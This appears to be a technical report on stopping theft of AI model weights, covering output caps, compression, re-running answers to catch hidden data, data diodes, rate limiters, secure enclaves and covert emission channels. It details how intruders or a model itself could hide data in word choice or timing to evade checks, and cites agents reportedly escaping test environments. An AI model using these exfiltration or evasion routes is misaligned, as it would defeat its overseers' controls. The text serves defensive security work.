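A limit is hard to set for a large provider because the answers it sends customers may add up to as much data as the model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of text a day. Rinberg's estimate that OpenAI produces this much text is rough, since he scaled it up from the traffic of a smaller service. Commenters have put both quantities higher, at 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights, but the ratio between them, which is what matters here, stays about the same.

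If the cap has to be at least as high as the legitimate traffic, an intruder who takes over all of that traffic needs one day to remove the uncompressed weights. With $k = 16$, the time falls to 1.5 hours, and with $k = 100$ to about 14 minutes. A provider would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours, as one commenter pointed out, but 14 minutes of failed requests could pass for an ordinary fault.

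Part of the answer is to send only what customers need. A model reads far more text than it writes, but users already have their own prompts and don't need the hidden reasoning, so neither should count towards the cap. That leaves the text of the answers. Researchers have studied ways to make this text smaller and to make it harder to hide anything in it.

### Compressing the legitimate text

Text is easier to compress than weights because much of it is predictable. If compression reduces a day's answers to a tenth of their size, the operator can lower the cap by the same factor without turning away any users.

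*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods. The simplest keeps every word. A small language model, which the operator could tolerate losing, runs on both sides of the boundary. Inside, it predicts each token of the answer from the tokens before it, and a coder uses fewer bits for tokens with higher predicted probabilities. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one at 99% takes about 0.015 bits. Outside, the same model makes the same predictions, and a decoder uses them to recover the exact text.

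With Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion learned numbers, real chatbot conversations shrank to 18% of their original size on average. The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained add-ons for ten topics to improve the model's predictions on each. The right add-on brought the average down to 9%. In practice, software has to pick the add-on, and given only the user's prompt, it identified the correct topic 55% of the time. The average size was still 10%, partly because even the wrong add-ons averaged 13%. A second collection of conversations gave similar figures.

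The original size is measured at roughly 2 bytes of text per token, as is Rinberg's 1 TB estimate, so this method would compress a terabyte of daily answers to about 100 GB. That is around 1.5 bits per token, about 15 times what Greenblatt assumed in his example of a book for everyone.

Greater savings require changing what the user receives. In the second method, the model writes a full answer and then rewrites it as briefly as possible, and the coder compresses the rewrite. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, ordinary solutions compressed to 7.3% of their original size. Compressed rewrites were 3.9% of that original size, or 3.4% when the researchers chose the most compressible of ten. The rewrites were about four times shorter than the full solutions, but they had lost the predictable phrases that compress best, so the compressed size only roughly halved. Picking the most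 compressible answer changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The tests covered only mathematics and programming, and the researchers didn't measure clarity. The short version may be less useful to a student who wants to understand a proof.

The third method reduces the data much further. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct. A large model inside replies, and the small model revises its draft. The large model's side can run a copy of the small model to reproduce the questions, so only the ten replies have to leave, at one bit each. This is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the data needed to send the large model's full answer.

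The researchers used two of Anthropic's models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Among problems that Haiku failed and Opus could solve, asking Opus questions led Haiku to the right answer 23% to 72% of the time on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku could achieve much of that improvement without Opus. When the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions as a control, it recovered 19% of its failures on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 23% with help from Opus. On AIME it did better without help, at 11% against 7%. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied, which would not happen in real use.

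So ten bits can't yet replace an answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest trying the questions first, then a rewrite, then exact compression if quality is too low. That order is sensible, but the operator has to set the cap for the actual mix of customer traffic, and answers that need exact compression will make up most of the volume. For planning, a tenfold reduction seems realistic for ordinary conversation, and a reduction of 25 to 30 times is plausible where short answers are acceptable.

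With these methods, the cap holds even if an intruder compromises the compression software, because the bits still have to pass the boundary, where hardware can count them. However, the intruder can use the same techniques to fit more stolen text into each bit, so better compression makes small secrets slightly easier to steal.

Compression works only if the small models on both sides make identical predictions. Different chips can round numbers differently, and one mismatch can garble the rest of the message. Sending answers to users word by word also adds overhead, because each internet packet usually carries at least 40 bytes (320 bits) of addressing and control data, while ten compressed tokens need only about 15 bits. Greenblatt proposed combining tokens for many users into one message. With ten tokens for each of 128 users, the 320 bits would be about a seventh of the total.

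### Re-running answers to find hidden data

To stay unnoticed, an intruder has to hide the stolen data in answers that look normal, a practice called steganography. For example, a compromised server could use the next bit of the stolen weights to choose between two equally natural words. Filters for strange text can't reliably catch this. Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to check whether the model would really have chosen those words.

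A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers that the server generates from a starting value called a seed. In the proposed system, the gateway that passes answers to customers records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. A server that hasn't been tampered with should have picked the same tokens as the trusted copy does with the same seed. The check takes several times less compute than generating the answer again, since the model can process a finished text in a single pass and work out which token the seed would have selected at every position.

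Honest servers still produce a different token occasionally because of rounding. The verification server therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding explains each mismatch, and accepts tokens above a threshold. This gives a ceiling on what an intruder can hide. If the server would accept any token in a set $A_t$ at position $t$, then an answer can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

hidden bits, where $|A_t|$ is the number of tokens in the set. A position with one acceptable token can carry nothing, and a position with two can carry one bit. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open at only about 2% of positions. For mismatches that fail the threshold, the researchers added a second test, whether the token was at least among the model's eight most likely choices. Even an intruder who gets such a token past the check can convey no more than 3 bits with it, compared with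 about 16 bits if any token were possible.

The researchers tested this on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 real prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, an intruder could hide data amounting to less than 0.5% of the traffic. This makes $f$ less than 0.005, so copying a 1 TB model out through 1 TB of daily text would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any hiding method under the study's assumptions, so a real intruder would probably hide less.

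The number of false alarms is less clear, because the published rate is 1% of honest tokens in one passage and 0.01% in another. A terabyte a day is about 500 billion tokens. If the verification server checked 1% of them, it would wrongly flag 500,000 tokens a day at the lower rate and 50 million at the higher one. Staff could not investigate these one by one, so they would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. The researchers deliberately leave open how best to group the flags, since that depends on how an intruder spreads the data.

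The random sample can be small. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A provider that sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample is about 0.0025% of a day's traffic.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the verification server is secure, the records are complete, and the intruder doesn't know which answers the server will check. The intruder also must not control the seeds, because choosing a seed is another way to choose the model's words. The verification server is easier to secure than the one that serves customers, because it doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out little more than its verdicts. An operator could keep it largely air-gapped.

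Commercial systems may also be less predictable than the ones in the experiments. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the resulting texts had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a model running on their own equipment. When outputs vary more on their own, there is more room to hide data in them, so a large provider would need to measure its own systems before relying on the 0.5% figure.

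Finally, the check is meant to detect a server that departs from the model's normal behaviour. If the model itself had learned to encode information in its choice of words, a re-run would produce the same words and raise no flag. This gap is serious for an operator who distrusts the model as well as outside hackers, although the model would first need some way to read the data.

The table applies the results to a 1 TB model whose customers receive 1 TB of text a day. The first three rows assume that the intruder takes over the entire allowance.

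| Measure | Data the intruder can send per day | Time at k = 1 | Time at k = 16 | Time at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| Exact compression of answers | 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Short rewrites, then compression | About 35 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days | 7 hours |
| Re-running answers, if the intruder stays hidden | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

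The gains from compression and checking don't multiply. The amount an intruder can hide depends on how many tokens go out and how many choices are acceptable for each token, and compressing the tokens changes neither. With exact compression and checking together, a hidden theft at $k = 1$ still takes 200 days, not the 2,000 it would take if the gains multiplied, while an open theft takes 10. Each measure deals with a different kind of intruder, which is a good reason to use both.

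The right-hand column shows that if thieves can compress frontier weights a hundredfold, none of these measures protects a large public service for more than two days, so the operator depends on a quick response. Nobody has publicly shown compression of that order on a frontier model, but an operator who needs a guarantee can't assume it is impossible.

### Several sites, busy hours and video

Large providers run the same model in many data centres, and each can have its own cap. If ten sites share a terabyte of daily text equally, each needs to send only 100 GB, and an intruder in one site needs ten times as long to copy the weights out. One commenter argued that this makes egress limits much more attractive than they look from company-wide totals.

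The argument works only if breaking into one site doesn't give access to the others. Sites usually run the same software under the same administrators, so one flaw or stolen password may let an intruder into all of them. The intruder can then take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in the original time. Each additional site also holds another full copy to protect, sometimes in another company's building. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. Its published examples of these controls include access approval and audit logs but not egress limits, although the list may not be complete.

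Demand also varies over the day. Suppose a service sends 100 GB on an average day, but its busiest hour has three times the average traffic. A link fast enough for that hour can carry 300 GB a day. An open theft of the 2 TB model with $k = 10$ then takes 16 hours instead of 2 days. A hidden theft is also easier, because two-thirds of the link is idle on average and can carry stolen data without delaying anyone's answers. The operator can close most of the gap between what the link can carry and what the service normally sends by also limiting the daily total, and can lower the peak by delaying work that isn't urgent.

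If customers use up the daily limit on an unusually busy day, the company must either turn some away or raise the limit, and it will be under strong commercial pressure to raise it. An intruder could also use up the limit deliberately to create this pressure. The company should therefore decide in advance who may raise the limit, by how much and for how long, and recalculate $T$ for the higher limit.

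Output other than text can far exceed all of these estimates. Brown and colleagues describe four profiles of daily use. The first is ten pages of text, and the others add one image, then 30 minutes of speech, and finally real-time video, which they treat as a future possibility. At 24 kilobits per second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, half an hour takes up 5.4 megabytes, or 180 times as much as the text. Half an hour of video at one megabit per second takes up 225 megabytes, or 7,500 times as much as the text. If 10,000 people watched that much video each day, they would receive 2.25 TB a day, more than the 2 TB model. Sound and pictures also have more room for hidden data, since small changes to them are hard to hear or see.

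For speech, the protected model can send text, and a less valuable model outside the boundary can turn it into sound. Images can work the same way if a written description is enough to produce them. But if the protected model generates video, the video has to cross the boundary, and a data cap low enough to protect the weights would allow very few viewers.

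## Building the one permitted link

A cap on outgoing data is only as reliable as the device that applies it. If the AI server counts its own traffic, an intruder who takes over the server can falsify the count. The operator therefore has to enforce the limit with equipment that the server can't control, ideally equipment with no settings to change.

### How a data diode moves a file

Moving a file through a data diode takes five steps:

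1. A computer on the sending side receives the file over an ordinary two-way network. It cuts the file into numbered packets and adds a checksum to each, a short number calculated from the packet's contents.
2. A laser or light-emitting diode turns the packets into pulses of light.
3. The fibre carries the pulses across the boundary.
4. A detector on the far side turns the light back into electrical signals. There is no light source on this side, so nothing can travel back.
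5. A second computer recalculates the checksums, discards damaged packets, reassembles the file and passes it on over its own network.

Ordinary fibre equipment combines a light source and a detector in one plug-in module, so anyone who builds a diode from standard parts has to remove or disconnect the unused half. A device that blocks the return direction only through a setting is not a diode, because the setting can be changed back.

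Because a diode has no return path, the sender cannot detect whether anything arrived, or even whether the receiver is switched on. On a normal internet connection, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, which lets the sender repeat missing ones and slow down if it is going too fast. Across a diode, the sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to recover lost packets on its own, and send at a speed that the receiver can certainly handle.

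Suppose an operator wants to bring 10 GB of software packages into a training cluster, in 10 million packets of 1,000 bytes, and one packet in 10,000 goes missing at random. If the operator sends everything once, about 1,000 packets will be missing. If the operator sends everything twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in 100 million, but with 10 million packets there is still about a 10% chance that at least one is missing.

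An error-correcting code does much better with less data. The simplest kind adds one repair packet to each group. Each bit of the repair packet records whether the number of 1s in that position, across the whole group, is odd or even. If one packet of the group goes missing, the receiver can work out every bit of it from the others. More elaborate codes, such as Reed–Solomon codes, let $r$ repair packets make up for any $r$ losses in a group. With 5 repair packets for every 100 data packets, a group fails only if at least 6 of its 105 packets go missing. The probability of this is approximately

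$$\binom{105}{6} \times (10^{-4})^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-15}$$

The file consists of 100,000 such groups, so the chance that any of them fails is about one in six billion.

| Method | Extra data | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Chance of an incomplete file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | 80 seconds | Almost certain |
| Send twice | 100% | 160 seconds | About 10% |
| Send three times | 200% | 240 seconds | About 1 in 100,000 |
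| 5 repair packets per 100 | 5% | 84 seconds | About 1 in 6 billion |

In practice, lost packets tend to come in bursts. If the receiving computer stalls briefly, it may miss thousands of packets in a row and lose entire groups. The sender can guard against this by mixing the packets of 1,000 groups, so that neighbouring packets belong to different groups. A burst of 5,000 lost packets then takes only 5 from each group, which the code can repair. At this speed, that covers a stall of about 40 milliseconds. Mixing doesn't help if the receiver is off for a minute, so operators also repeat whole transmissions on a schedule. Otherwise, someone on the receiving side has to notice the gap and send a small message out to ask for another copy.

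Power plants usually point the diode outwards, so that readings can leave and commands can't enter. An AI developer who wants to keep model weights from leaving points it inwards. In either direction, the diode doesn't filter the data by content, so a malicious software package crosses it as easily as a harmless one.

### Adding a path for the answers

A service that takes questions and returns answers needs data to move both ways, so the operator has to add a second diode pointing out. The system as a whole then no longer limits the direction of data, and an intruder regains much of what the first diode blocked. The intruder can disguise commands as questions and stolen data as answers, and can see the result of each command before choosing the next.

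The remaining advantage is separate control over each path. The inward path can be fast enough for long documents while the outward path is thousands of times slower. An ordinary connection couldn't work this way because the receiver has to send acknowledgements, typically one for every two packets. The smallest message on a standard wired network is 64 bytes, so if packets of 1,500 bytes arrived all day at one gigabit per second, the acknowledgements alone would come to about 230 GB. Keeping a 2 TB model safe for a year from a thief who could compress it a hundredfold would require capping outward traffic at 55 MB a day, and the acknowledgements would be more than 4,000 times that.

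An operator with two diodes should not send acknowledgements through the outward one, because they would use up the allowance and a compromised server could hide data in them. The inward path can keep using repair packets, as if the outward path didn't exist.

### Limiting the rate in hardware

The simplest rate limiter is a slow line. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable has a maximum throughput, which can rule out large-scale theft through it even if someone violates the security protocols. The line has to be deliberately slow, because normal data-centre links are far too fast. At 100 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes less than three minutes to transfer. Speed also depends on the equipment at the ends of the cable, so the same fibre can carry a thousand times more data after someone swaps the modules.

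The component that limits the link's speed has to be on the far side of the boundary from the AI server. If the server's own transmitter sets that speed, an intruder might be able to raise it. A receiver that reads one bit at a time at a fixed, slow rate prevents this, because it can't register anything faster.

A separate box can apply a more flexible limit with a counter, a method that network engineers call a token bucket. The counter rises by $r$ bytes every second until it reaches a ceiling $b$. Each outgoing message lowers the counter by the message's length, and the box discards any message that is longer than the remaining count. The most that can leave in $t$ seconds is then

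$$D(t) = b + rt$$

A cap of 55 megabytes a day corresponds to $r$ of about 637 bytes per second. A ceiling of 5 megabytes lets the service handle a sudden rush of questions while keeping the total that can leave on any one day to 60 megabytes at most. Over a year, the extra 5 megabytes hardly matter.

A small design mistake can undo this. If the counter starts full whenever the box is switched on, each restart lets out another 5 megabytes. A box that restarted every minute would let out about 7.2 GB a day, and the theft that should have taken a year would take less than three days. Starting the counter at zero and giving the box a power supply that the AI server can't influence prevents this.

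This counter is simple enough to build as a fixed circuit, with no operating system and no management connection. To raise the limit, someone would then have to open a locked cabinet and replace a part. This is inconvenient on a busy day, but it prevents an intruder with full control of the network from raising the limit.

The counter also misses information carried by the timing of messages. Suppose the server sends one message per second and an observer can measure its arrival to the nearest millisecond. The choice among 1,000 possible moments conveys about 10 bits. At roughly 108 kilobytes a day, this covert channel is too slow to steal weights but fast enough to send a 256-bit cryptographic key in 26 seconds. The limiter can close it by sending a message of the same length at every tick of its own clock, with filler when no answer is waiting. Users then wait slightly longer for their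 answers.

### Fixed formats and content filters

A rate limiter treats all bits alike, so a password can leave within the allowance. Fixing the format of each message, with a set length, set fields and a list of permitted values for each field, can reduce this risk. A field with $n$ permitted values can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. If an AI system that plans repairs replies with one of 8 actions, a part number from 0 to 999 and a day of the year, each reply can carry about 21.5 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 12 replies.

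Adding a 500-character comment field, however, would allow about 3,285 more bits, given 95 possible characters in each position, which is enough to hold the key 12 times. Fixed formats therefore protect small secrets well if the answers are forms, but not if they are text, which is what most people want from a language model.

Even for text, a fixed format helps protect the machine that receives it. A program that accepts only plain characters in messages of one length can be very short, so it is less likely to contain a bug that lets a malformed message take over the receiver.

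Content filters also examine what a message says. Engineers often call them guards and place them between security domains, which are networks with different levels of trust. A guard checks each message against its rules, then passes it on, blocks it or holds it for a person to check. A stricter guard writes a new message that contains only the approved content, which removes anything hidden in unused fields or unusual formatting, though not data hidden in the choice of words. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its catalogue of security controls that the more advanced filters are generally not available in off-the-shelf products. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces this text and adds its own requirements for incoming data.

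Those requirements show how difficult filtering is. All data from outside first enters a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools look for material designed to corrupt a model during training or manipulate it in use, and people review what the tools flag. Data can move on only after it passes these checks. But according to the draft, even the best detection methods are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, and organisations should fund research into better ones.

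A guard can also be attacked, because it runs fairly complicated software on messages that an intruder may have written, and a flaw in that software could give the intruder control of the guard. The order of the devices therefore matters. If the rate limiter comes after the guard on the way out, a compromised guard still can't exceed the cap. If the guard comes last, an intruder who controls it could at least send out everything stored on it with no rate limit.

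### Network cards that enforce rules

A newer option is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. It can inspect and block traffic without relying on the server it is plugged into (the host). In September 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, introduced Sentry, a program that runs on its BlueField-4 cards and monitors AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the company developed the wider platform that Sentry belongs to partly in response to reports of agents escaping from test environments.

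In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, the agent's programs run on one machine and reach the model over the network. The card sits on the only path between them, so it can inspect their communication and stop an agent that crosses its software boundary. It also examines the host's memory, so it can check what the agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain threats within milliseconds.

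The separation from the host is an improvement over a firewall on the same machine. In the card's strictest mode, the host sees an ordinary network card and has no access to the card's management functions, according to an NVIDIA deployment guide. If an agent escaped its sandbox and took over the host's operating system, the card would still be between the agent and the network.

But someone has to write the rules the card enforces, and those rules can change. Its gateway is built on Envoy, a general-purpose open-source program for handling network traffic. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* reports that another company, Spectro Cloud, is adding Sentry to a product that sets up the card and keeps a single policy synchronized across software and hardware. This is convenient for administrators, but one mistake in the policy or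 one stolen administrator password could weaken both layers.

In the July 2026 escapes, a programmable card with a rule allowing traffic to Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, would have let the agents' requests through unless it recognised them as an attack. A data diode would have blocked them without needing to identify the attack.

| Device | What it limits | If an intruder controls the AI server | How someone could remove the limit |
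|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Direction | Still holds | Install a return fibre and light source |
| Rate limiter built as a fixed circuit | Rate and volume | Still holds | Replace the part or run a cable around it |
| Format checker on separate hardware | Bits per message | Holds unless the checker has an exploitable flaw | Change the permitted format |
| Content filter | What messages contain | Holds against data that the filter can recognise | Change the rules or take over the filter |
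| Programmable network card | Whatever its rules cover | Designed to hold; the evidence comes from the vendor | Change the rules through the management software |

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

Two recent designs show how these devices could fit together in a whole facility. Both aim for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) explained that a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. She estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing level 2 or getting to level 3, and that some were much lower. This was her own impression, since companies don't publish their level, and it is now more than a year old.

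Level 3 mostly requires applying known controls. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND sets out 262 of them and expects an organisation to be able to introduce them step by step within 6 to 12 months. Level 5 takes years because it requires new buildings and new chip features. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from several AI developers, and co-wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The first version of the standard, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that need the most advance planning. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars.

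The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a wider network for research, training and internal use of the models, with no connection to any external network. It can span several sites, including offices in a city, if encrypted lines connect them and every site meets the same physical requirements. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The standard's drafters are unsure whether even this is enough to protect against a state.

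The weight enclaves are inside this network and include the machines that train the model and those that run it. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined environments in the wider network, away from the weights.

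The draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped, which is misleading. They accept questions and new code from the wider network and send answers back, so they have a limited network connection. Only the wider network is air-gapped in the usual sense, because it has no external connection. An intruder would have to get the weights past the limit at the enclave's boundary and then out of the wider network.

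The hardware cap on the enclave's outgoing data is the main protection against theft of the weights, and monitoring is an additional layer. According to the draft, the cap works only if the protected models are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and an organisation needs other controls if they are not.

The assumption is reasonable for written answers to an internal research team, but it fails for some kinds of research. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the intermediate results inside a model as it processes text. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes, one token generates 2 megabytes. A million tokens would generate 2 TB, as much as the weights of a large model. The draft places such work inside the enclave, so that only the conclusions need to leave. It also suggests removing the model's hidden reasoning, combining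 results before sending them, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment that a less capable model can carry out.

Each program added to the enclave gives an attacker another possible way in. Moving work inside would also stop researchers from changing a few lines of code and immediately trying again. An operator might reasonably decide that some experiments aren't worth either a higher cap or more software near the weights.

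The cap also rules out copying the model between enclaves over the network, because sending 2 TB at 55 megabytes a day would take about 100 years. Under the draft, staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. The largest legitimate transfers of weights therefore depend on people and on keeping the encryption keys safe. The draft requires two authorised people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

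The text doesn't set a figure for the cap. Organisations are supposed to calculate one from the size of the model and the attacker they expect, and specific thresholds are listed as an open question. This makes sense given how much models differ, but two organisations could follow the same text and end up with caps that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The wider network has no publicly accessible components, so a company can't serve ordinary customers from it. The main intended user is a developer close to automating its own AI research, for which internal use might be worth more than sales. This partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question of whether anyone could still run a model for users at level 5. Under the draft, only staff and internal AI systems could use the model.

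### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has a narrower scope. Its facilities would only run models that have already been trained, which is called inference. This makes the design much simpler because researchers don't need to keep changing the software.

The design strictly partitions the facility into parts with separate jobs and controls what can pass between them, so that if an intruder takes over one part, the others remain protected. Data diodes allow data to flow in only one direction. For exchanges between the parts, RAND proposes formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that each protocol follows its specification.

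A fixed 128-byte message has $2^{1024}$ possible values, far more than any test could try, but a proof can cover all of them. Proofs work best for small components with few features, so they fit well with fixed formats and simple circuits. RAND therefore recommends including only the features the facility needs and carrying the design through from the initial concept to the circuits.

However, a proof covers only what engineers put in the specification. If they specify the contents of messages but not their timing, the protocol can pass every proof and still leak data through timing. Proving that only well-formed answers can leave also doesn't rule out stolen data hidden in an answer's wording. A facility that sends out free text would therefore still need to cap its volume, even with diodes and verified protocols.

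*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), describes one way to arrive at a similar design. They began with the steps that the data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and then defined how each remaining controller should behave. They repeated this process in increasing detail. The resulting data centre would have fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. Its service would tolerate delays and would not always be available.

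They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre offers only limited benefits. Thiergart argued in her talk that a more complex system gives attackers more to exploit, so level 5 requires radical simplification. This simplification has drawbacks. Fixed software makes it harder to repair a flaw or install a better model, and restricted access makes it harder to replace a broken part. A service that tolerates delays can hold answers while it checks them and then send them on a fixed schedule, but this would frustrate anyone used to immediate replies.

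RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facilities unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response seems the hardest of these uses to support, because people need answers quickly and the situation may change in ways the fixed software wasn't designed to handle. Analysing documents overnight for an intelligence agency would be easier to support.

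### Where the two designs differ

The SL5 draft covers the whole process of developing a model, so its enclave has to accept new code. RAND's facility receives a finished model, so its software can stay fixed. That gives an attacker fewer chances to introduce malicious code after the facility is built, but the facility can't be used to develop the next model.

The two designs also differ in their main guarantee. The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave the enclave, while RAND controls the direction of each flow and seeks proof that the protocols between partitions behave correctly. An operator could combine the two by putting a rate limiter on the outward diode of a RAND facility. A developer could also train a model in a weight enclave, carry it on encrypted media to a separate inference facility, and use it there for government work.

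They also differ on timing. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even from the server they are installed in, and acknowledges that current commercial chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. RAND says its facilities could be built today with proven technologies.

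That claim is plausible for the individual components, because data diodes are established products and engineers have formally verified small systems before. It is less certain for a complete data centre, where thousands of AI chips running complicated software would sit behind the verified boundaries. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that no finished prototype existed in August 2026. The SL5 draft also sets out requirements for future facilities and does not describe a working one. There is no public evidence that anyone has built either design, so nobody has been able to measure how much useful work researchers could do inside one.

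## Shielding rooms and equipment

Data diodes and rate limiters control only the data that passes through them. A working computer also gives off radio waves, heat, sound and light, and it changes the current in its power line. These effects carry some information about what the computer is doing, even when no network cable is plugged in.

### Why a disconnected computer gives off signals

A processor works by switching billions of small currents on and off. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field around its wire, and the wires and metal tracks on the circuit board act as antennas, sending out some of the energy as radio waves. When the processor works harder, it draws more current, heats up and makes the fans spin faster. Indicator lights blink with disk or network activity. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology,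 points out that these signals depend on the data because the work does.

An outsider can use the signals in two ways. In a side-channel attack, the outsider infers a secret by measuring a machine that is working normally. For example, an encryption step may draw more power when a bit of the key is 1. In a covert channel, software on the machine deliberately varies one of the signals to send a message. Keeping malicious software off the machine prevents most covert channels but not side-channel attacks.

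Research on air-gapped machines mostly concerns covert channels. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that malicious software has already infected a machine inside, that a receiver is within range and that nothing interferes with the signal. Companies usually try to prevent the infection, but an AI developer may have to assume it has already happened, because the software it distrusts could be the model itself or code the model wrote.

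### Fast enough for a key, too slow for a model

The table combines the rates and distances listed in two studies of such channels, *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) and *LED-it-GO* (2017). The fourth column shows how long it would take to send a 256-bit cryptographic key at each rate.

| Signal | Published rates | Distance or receiver | Time to send a 256-bit key | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
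| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours to 11 days | Space between machines |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit per second | Phone, observer or radio receiver | 4 to 21 minutes | No phones or unneeded USB devices |
| Magnetic field | Up to 5 bits per second in one study | Nearby phone | 51 seconds or more | Distance; no phones |
| Sound | 0.25–166 bits per second | About 15 m | 1.5 seconds to 17 minutes | No speakers or microphones |
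| Radio | 1–1,000 bits per second | About 5–10 m | 0.3 seconds to 4 minutes | Shielding and distance |
| Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | Sensor on the power line | 0.3 or 26 seconds | Power filters |
| Light | 15–4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.06 to 17 seconds | No windows; covered lights |

Every class of channel except heat can send a key in under half an hour. But even at 4,000 bits per second, sending a 2 TB model would take about 127 years, or 15 months if thieves could compress it a hundredfold. Choi and colleagues also see low-rate channels as suited to short secrets rather than bulk data. The two lists give different speeds for one radio channel, 4,800 bits per second in the older list and 160 to 640 in the newer one, but even at the higher speed, stealing the uncompressed weights would take more than a century. However, an attacker who already has an encrypted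 backup of the weights can use a leaked key to decrypt it.

Each study measured its rate under its own conditions. A noisy machine room would probably lower the rates, but a better receiver could raise them, so they aren't upper limits. Each rate is also for a single transmitter. If an intruder could control a thousand indicator lights and read each one separately at the top rate, the 127 years would fall to about 46 days. Removing windows doesn't fully solve this, because many data centres have security cameras pointed at the equipment. Covering or disconnecting the lights is cheap and keeps an intruder from reading them through either windows or cameras.

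Signals can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) reports that some circuit boards without radio hardware are sensitive enough to radio signals to receive data, and describes tests with a transmitter 3 m and 20 m away. If software inside is waiting for an instruction, a 20-character command (160 bits) could reach it in under three minutes at one bit per second.

### Weakening the signal before anyone receives it

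Under Shannon's formula, a channel's capacity depends on the ratio of signal to noise at the receiver. A defender can lower that capacity by making the equipment emit less, weakening the signal on its way out, or keeping receivers away.

Engineers can limit emissions at the source by separating circuits that handle secrets from other circuits, shielding individual wires, filtering power and data lines, and putting the whole unit in a conductive box. According to *TEMPEST and RED/BLACK Mechanical Design*, a training text for engineers, none of these measures is guaranteed to work on its own, because signals also travel by indirect paths. Engineers have to control emissions at every level, from the circuit card to the complete system. Operators can also remove parts that an isolated machine doesn't need, such as speakers and wireless chips.

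Distance is often the cheapest protection. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so moving the receiver from 10 m to 300 m away weakens the signal by about 30 decibels (dB), or a thousandfold. Distance weakens a signal much less if it gets onto a metal wire or pipe, which can carry it out of the building. Replacing copper data cables with optical fibre removes many of these paths, because glass doesn't conduct electricity.

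Phones are the main concern at the receiving end. A phone has a microphone, a camera, a magnetic sensor and its own radio link, so it could pick up several of the signals in the table and pass them on. If someone carries one into the room, distance and shielding no longer protect against it. Banning phones is much cheaper than building a shielded room, but staff have to enforce the ban every day.

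A defender can also add noise. *Talking to the Airgap* mentions constant jamming as a complement to shielding. But jamming may interfere with the operator's own equipment or break radio regulations, and a sender can make up for noise by transmitting more slowly.

Protecting a key takes far more attenuation than protecting the weights. When a signal is much weaker than the noise, Shannon's formula simplifies to

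$$C \approx 1.44\,B\,\frac{S}{N}$$

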